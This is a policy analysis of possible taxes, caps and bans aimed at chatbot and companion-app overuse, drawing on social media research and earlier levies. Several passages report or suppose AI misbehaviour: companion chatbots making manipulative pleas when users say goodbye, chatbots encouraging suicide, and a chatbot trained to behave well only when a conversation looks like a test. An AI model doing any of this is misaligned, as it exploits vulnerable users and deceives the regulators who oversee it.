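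Here *x* is the time a user spends on the platform, and *f* converts the excess over a threshold into a charge. Suppose the threshold is 60 minutes a day and the charge is 40 cents for each hour beyond it. The company then pays nothing for users who spend 20 or 50 minutes a day, and 60 cents a day for a user who spends 150 minutes.

Carnovale and Ramirez propose a levy proportional to what the company earns from an extra unit of the average user's time, because the harm to mental health is hard to price. The regulator would need the company's accounts but no estimate of the harm. If the levy takes everything an extra hour earns, the company gains nothing by prolonging a session. But an extra hour from a flat-fee subscriber brings in no revenue, so the levy on it would be zero. Regulators could divide a $10 fee by 30 hours of use and charge 33 cents an hour, but that average is a poor measure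 of what the company gains from a longer session.

A company might respond by no longer sending notifications to users who are close to the threshold. Belgroun and colleagues would add a separate charge for notifications:

*t*<sub>n</sub>(*n*) = 0 if *n* is below the threshold *n̄*, and *f*<sub>n</sub>(*n* − *n̄*) otherwise

where *n* is the number of notifications a user receives. This would suit companion apps that pester absent users. But a chatbot can also hold people by ending every reply with a question, which requires no notification.

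The more serious problem is that an hour of algebra tutoring counts the same as an hour with a companion that claims to need the user. A student revising for exams would cross the threshold every day. The government can't solve this by exempting assistants, because people use the same product for tutoring and for company. It would also have to decide what counts as use, since an AI agent can work on a spreadsheet for three hours without taking up any of its user's time.

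A levy could instead apply only to time past a limit that the user has set. This would distinguish the student from someone who meant to stop at eleven. But companies would pay less if fewer people set limits, so the law would also have to require companies to offer limits prominently.

### Measured exposure to harm

Popa-Wyatt proposes a levy on the "Harmful Content Exposure Rate", the share of everything a platform shows its users that falls into categories an independent regulator defines as harmful. A platform could pay less by demoting such material or slowing its spread, without deleting any posts. Popa-Wyatt notes that YouTube already estimates a similar figure, the share of views going to videos that break its rules.

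A levy on measured harm comes closest to charging for harm directly, but it is difficult to apply to private conversations. A reviewer can label a video once for millions of viewers, whereas each chatbot reply is new, is usually seen by only one person, and may be harmless by itself. Auditors would have to read people's conversations or rely on software to flag harmful replies. If 1 reply in 1,000 were harmful, and the software caught it but also flagged 2 harmless ones, two-thirds of the levy would fall on harmless replies.

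A levy based on the share of replies that are harmful can also encourage companies to increase engagement. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 harmful replies among 10,000, a rate of 0.2%. If the company gets users to exchange twice as many messages and all the extra replies are harmless, the rate falls to 0.1% and the levy falls too, although users have received just as many harmful replies and spent more time chatting. A charge per harmful reply would avoid this.

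Regulators could avoid reading private chats by running thousands of scripted conversations with chatbots, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and charging companies for each manipulative answer to a goodbye. Of the six apps they tested, PolyBuzz, which gave such answers 59% of the time, would have owed the most, and Flourish would have owed nothing. But a company could train its chatbot to behave well whenever a conversation resembled a test, and a short script can't reproduce an attachment that has grown over a year.

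Popa-Wyatt argues that her levy leaves speech free and charges only for amplification. That distinction is harder to draw when a company's own chatbot writes the words. An American court might treat a charge on certain kinds of reply as a penalty on speech.

### Proposals that come close

There seems to be no published proposal for a levy on chatbot engagement itself. Gluck and Fryc, who track American chatbot bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, sort the provisions into six areas, none of which is taxation. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list eight AI harms that might justify a tax, from higher electricity prices to catastrophic risk, but not dependence on chatbots. Their closest suggestion is that a tax on data centers' water or energy could fund a database of chatbot-related mental health incidents.

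Most proposed AI taxes are about jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, with rates that rise with unemployment. Digital Today reported that the investor Mark Cuban suggested a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. A token tax would charge far more for heavy computing than for heavy attachment to a chatbot. Under Cuban's proposal, the tax on a chatbot that gives 30 replies an hour, each 200 tokens long, would be at most 0.3 cents an hour, or about 6 cents if it also counted the earlier conversation that the model reprocesses before each reply. A programmer whose agent uses 10 million tokens in a day could owe as much as $5.

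Some state proposals on social media mention mental health but don't charge for harm to it. In CommonWealth Beacon's *It's time to hold social media companies accountable*, a Massachusetts legislator describes a bill "taxing the mental health impacts of social media" that would charge platforms based on their number of users in the state. Bilyk (2026), in *Illinois 'social media tax' unconstitutional, illegal, lawsuit says*, reports that Illinois has also adopted a per-user fee. Such a fee is the same for someone who opens an app once a month as for someone who uses it five hours a day. A company could respond by dropping light users and trying to earn more from the rest, which is the opposite of what a levy on overuse should achieve.

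A Colorado bill would target revenue more like that of companion apps. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Online Add-on Transaction Fee Youth Service Enterprise* (2026), it would put a fee on add-on purchases in online games for young people and spend the money on mental health services. Legislators could extend the fee to the in-app currencies that companion apps sell, but if it were a fixed amount per purchase, apps could reduce the total fees by selling bigger bundles less often. By contrast, Australia's draft 2.25% levy on large platforms, which is meant to support news publishers, excludes pure AI chatbot services, according to *Australia unveils a 2.25% levy on Meta, Google, and TikTok* (2026).

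### An hourly rate from the social media experiment

Nobody has measured the uncounted cost of an hour with a chatbot. The nearest estimate is for social media. Allcott and colleagues estimated from an experiment that people overused it by 48 minutes a day, which resulted in a loss of $4.62 per person over three weeks.

It is tempting to calculate a levy directly from those two numbers. Overuse of 48 minutes a day is 16.8 hours in three weeks. If demand is a straight line, the net loss rises from nothing on the first minute of overuse to the full uncounted cost, *c*, on the last. The total loss is then a triangle:

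$4.62 = ½ × *c* × 16.8, so *c* = $0.55 an hour

But in the same experiment, paying people $2.50 for each hour they gave up cut their use by 56 minutes a day. If the response were proportional, a levy of 55 cents an hour would cut use by only about 12 minutes a day, a quarter of the overuse that the levy is supposed to remove.

Part of this gap comes from mixing two estimates. Allcott and colleagues based the $4.62 on 24.3 minutes a day, not 48. That figure is the immediate effect of letting people set time limits, and it comes to about 8.5 hours over three weeks. Using 8.5 hours in the formula gives a *c* of $1.09, the corrective tax they report. The average loss is then about 54 cents per hour of overuse, not the 28 cents that comes from dividing by 16.8.

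In the model, habit formation makes the long-run reduction in use about twice the immediate one. Using the apps for one minute less a day over three weeks leads people to use them about a third of a minute less a day over the next three, and these reductions build on each other.

| Levy per hour | Immediate cut in daily use | Long-run cut in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| $0.55 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
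| $1.09 | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |

The $1.09 is a rough figure, and other ways of analyzing the same experiment gave between about $1 and $3. The long-run column is less certain than the immediate one, because the effect of the time limits shrank slightly during the study, when under the model it should have grown. Allcott and colleagues could not do a full welfare analysis because they did not know whether people who used social media less for a long time would feel calmer or miss their friends. The figure covers only what users lose through poor self-control, so a levy for harm to other people would be added to it.

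Even $1.09 an hour would be a heavy charge. Participants used the apps for 153 minutes a day. If they bore the whole levy and it cut their use to 105 minutes, each would still pay about $40 over three weeks to avoid a loss of $4.62, by the simple calculation. The government could return the $40 or spend it on something useful, so society wouldn't lose it, but a user who got nothing back would be much worse off.

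### Who pays when the product is free

A company that pays a levy may pass the cost on to others. Belgroun and colleagues note that under their levy, platforms and advertisers would share the burden according to how strongly each responds to prices. When Britain introduced a 2% tax on digital services in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to the price of ads shown there.

An hourly levy on a free chatbot would also work differently from the payment in the experiment. Participants knew that every hour would cost them $2.50, but users of a free chatbot would see no price unless the company started charging one. The levy would have to work mainly by changing the company's incentives, and a small charge might be enough to do that. In an earlier invented example, an hour of chat earned 40 cents from ads and cost 30 cents to serve. A levy of 11 cents would make each extra hour unprofitable, so the company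 would no longer have a reason to prolong conversations. But the company could also make the hour profitable again by showing three more ads, which would shift the burden of the levy to users.

A company that charges a flat fee already has a reason to limit heavy use, and an hourly levy would strengthen it. The company would probably respond with tighter limits or a higher price. Faivre and Cen note that a price rise can still reduce harm by lowering demand. That depends on whether the people at risk are the ones who leave. A casual user may cancel when the price goes from $10 to $15, while someone who sees the chatbot as her partner pays the extra $5. Belgroun and colleagues cite evidence linking social disadvantage to more time on social media and digital games. If chatbot use follows the same pattern, an hourly charge that companies pass on to users would fall hardest on people with little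 money.

### One rate for very different users

Allcott and colleagues found that self-control problems added an average of 48 minutes a day, but less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If everyone responded to prices in the same way, the right levy would be under 23 cents an hour for the first group and over $2.27 for the second. A uniform levy of $1.09 would charge the first group more than 4.8 times what it should and the second less than half. Since a few people with severe problems pull up the average, most people would probably pay too much.

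The best single rate may also be well below the average harm. It should give more weight to people whose behavior the levy would change, because charging the others achieves little. Suppose an attached user's hours each do $3 of uncounted harm, and a levy of $1 would cut her use by 5 minutes a day. A casual user's hours do no harm, and the same levy would cut his by 20 minutes. The simple average of the harm is $1.50 an hour, but the best uniform levy is

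(5 × $3 + 20 × $0) ÷ (5 + 20) = $0.60

At $1.50, the levy would reduce casual users' harmless chat too much to justify the small reduction in attached users' overuse. If attachment makes people less sensitive to price, as seems likely, a levy is least effective for attached users, whose overuse it is meant to reduce.

A threshold helps by exempting light users, but heavy use is not necessarily overuse. In the experiment where people gave up ChatGPT, those who had used AI more did not gain more from stopping.

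### Lessons from soft drinks and digital ads

The British levy on soft drinks is the most encouraging precedent. When it began in 2018, manufacturers paid 18 pence a liter on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters, 24 pence on those with at least 8 grams, and nothing on those with less than 5. Popa-Wyatt cites it as a case where manufacturers changed their recipes instead of leaving customers to rely on willpower. They had two years' notice, so many could change their recipes before the levy took effect.

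The sugar levy suited soft drinks because a laboratory can measure the sugar in a bottle, every bottle of a brand is the same, and manufacturers can replace sugar with sweetener. A chatbot has no such ingredient. Time spent is easy to measure, but it isn't the harmful part, and a company couldn't remove it without removing the product. A chatbot's pleas to stay are more like sugar, since a company can remove them and leave the rest of the conversation much as it was. The levy also gave manufacturers no reason to go below 5 grams, and a chatbot company would likewise do just enough to meet the legal threshold.

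Taxes on digital advertising have been less successful so far. Maryland passed the first in the United States in February 2021, inspired by Romer's idea, according to Towson University's *Taxing the Digital Economy*. The tax exempts companies with less than $100 million in total annual global revenue. Its top rate is 10%, so companies keep at least 90 cents of each ad dollar and have little reason to make the move away from advertising that Romer hoped for.

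Maryland's tax has also spent years in court. In August 2026, the state's tax court found that it violated the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act, which bars states from singling out electronic commerce for taxes (Talamonti, *Maryland ruling may impact new Illinois taxes*, 2026). Illinois's social media and digital advertising taxes take effect on January 1, 2027, and the trade group NetChoice has already sued to block them (WTTW News, *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes*, 2026). The group relies on the same federal law and on the Constitution (MediaPost, *NetChoice Sues To Strike Down Illinois Taxes On Targeted Ads, Social Platforms*, 2026).

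Opponents of Maryland's tax warned that companies would pass its cost on to local businesses. The Progressive Policy Institute estimated that cheap digital ads were saving the state's businesses and consumers between $1.2 billion and $2 billion a year. Maryland tried to stop companies from adding the tax to customers' bills as a separate charge, but in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the restriction violated their freedom of speech.

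Stapleton (2026), in *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan*, reports that Chicago's new social media tax brought in more than officials expected, though it faces a lawsuit. The revenue helps the city's budget but doesn't show that anyone's use of social media has changed.

The law applied against Maryland's tax restricts only states and local governments, so it would not block a federal levy. Faivre and Cen add that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other regulation needs enough votes to overcome a filibuster. This gives a levy a practical advantage over the chatbot bills now stalled in Congress. Legislators would still have to decide which products to tax, a question that Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes as unsettled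 for AI in general.

### When a limit works better than a price

If most of the harm falls on a few users, a levy on every hour is a poor way to prevent it. Suppose an app has 100 users. Ninety of them chat harmlessly for 20 hours a month. The other ten chat for 90 hours, and each hour past 60 seems worth $1 to them but does $2 of harm that they ignore. The harm comes to $600 a month, or about 22 cents for each of the 2,700 hours of use. The table assumes that users pay the levy themselves.

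| Rule | Effect on the 90 light users | Effect on the 10 heavy users | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy of 22 cents on every hour | Each pays $4.40 | Each pays about $20 and uses the app as before | $600 |
| Levy of $2 on each hour past 60 | None | They stop at 60 hours | $0 |
| Cap of 60 hours | None | They stop at 60 hours | $0 |
| Levy of 50 cents on each hour past 60 | None | Each pays $15 and uses the app as before | $600 |
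| Cap of 70 hours | None | They stop at 70 hours | $200 |

With perfect information, the $2 levy is slightly better than the 60-hour cap, because someone who values the 61st hour at $3 could pay and continue, while the cap would stop her. In the last two rows, where the regulator makes a mistake, a levy that is too low achieves nothing, but a cap that is too loose still prevents two-thirds of the harm. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that limits tend to be safer when harm rises steeply with quantity, and prices tend to be safer when the cost of cutting back rises steeply. Since even the social media rate is so uncertain, his result favors a limit wherever harm jumps sharply above some level of use, though nobody has yet shown that chatbot harm does so.

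The law should ban some chatbot behavior rather than price or cap it. Encouraging a user to kill herself, for example, has an efficient quantity of zero. A levy would be counterproductive if the company treated it as a fee for permission, a risk that Faivre and Cen also raise. A ban also suits chatbots' pleas for users to stay in a conversation, which users would hardly miss.

Popa-Wyatt opposes bans, and she has evidence that one has worked badly. Three months after Australia barred children under 16 from major social media platforms, 85% of under-16s were still using them, and some had begun to turn to less regulated services, including AI companions. The ban also left the platforms with the same incentive to hold everyone else's attention. These are good arguments against banning users but weaker ones against banning a feature, because the company has to comply and a child can't get around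 the rule by lying about her age.

Limits can also differ from person to person. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues argue that tools that let people choose how much help they need suit digital addiction better than broad, uniform measures. Their options do not include a tax. In their experiment, some people who reached their own time limit could extend it at once, while others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes or could not extend it at all. The delay is meant to give temptation time to fade. A companion app could similarly hold back its next reply for five minutes once a user passes the limit she set, and if she had a good reason to continue, she would lose only that time.
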